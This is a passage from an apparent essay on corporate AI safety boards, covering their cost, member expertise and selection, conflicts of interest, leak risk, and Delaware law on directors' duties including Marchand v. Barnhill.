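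Schuett replies that rushing is expensive too. Alphabet's shares fell by 9%, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss is a good reason to check demonstrations, but it has little bearing on safety boards, which look for catastrophic dangers rather than factual errors. Commercial self-interest will probably justify only some tests, and a binding board matters most for the rest.

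### Whether the members would be up to it

A board with a veto needs members who can tell a useful test from a pointless one, and few people can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a distinguished career in machine learning does not qualify someone by itself. Schuett finds that few people know both AI and auditing, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. A board can also hire outside experts for particular questions, which is easier than finding directors who are expert in biology, hacking and machine learning all at once.

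Poor appointments can end a board before it does any work. Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after protests over some of the members. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate committee carefully choose the first members. Letting the board choose later members protects it from capture by management, but could let a mediocre board pick its own successors. They accept that a powerful board also needs oversight, and raise the option of a central body that oversees the boards of several companies.

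Employees on a safety board may want to please their colleagues, and they often own shares in the company. Outside members also have conflicts of interest if they want more work from the company or hope to join it. The practical solution is to appoint both, publish members' financial interests and bar members from decisions in which they have a personal stake.

The risk of leaks is limited because a board usually needs test results and access to run further tests, not a copy of the model's weights. Stix and colleagues suggest that outside experts sign confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises, in a secure environment from which they cannot take data. Directors, auditors and lawyers already handle secrets of comparable value. The company must tell members in advance whom they may talk to, or it will face a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three researchers.

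### The directors' duty to keep control

Directors may object that the law does not let them give away the final decision. Delaware courts have sometimes refused to enforce agreements that restricted directors' judgement too much. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the state's corporation law has expressly allowed a company to sign a contract with a shareholder that requires somebody's consent before the company acts. An outside safety board that owned a share could probably use this provision. The directors would still owe the company their usual duties when signing the contract and when deciding whether to keep to it.

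Directors' legal duties are also a reason to have a safety board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The directors had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about food safety from management. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk so central to the business. At an AI developer, dangerous models would very likely count as such a risk.

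The ruling requires oversight but not a veto, so an advisory committee with good information might satisfy it. Directors who want to keep final authority can still make a safety board's decision binding on management by letting the board hold back a model until the directors have met, heard both sides and voted on the record.
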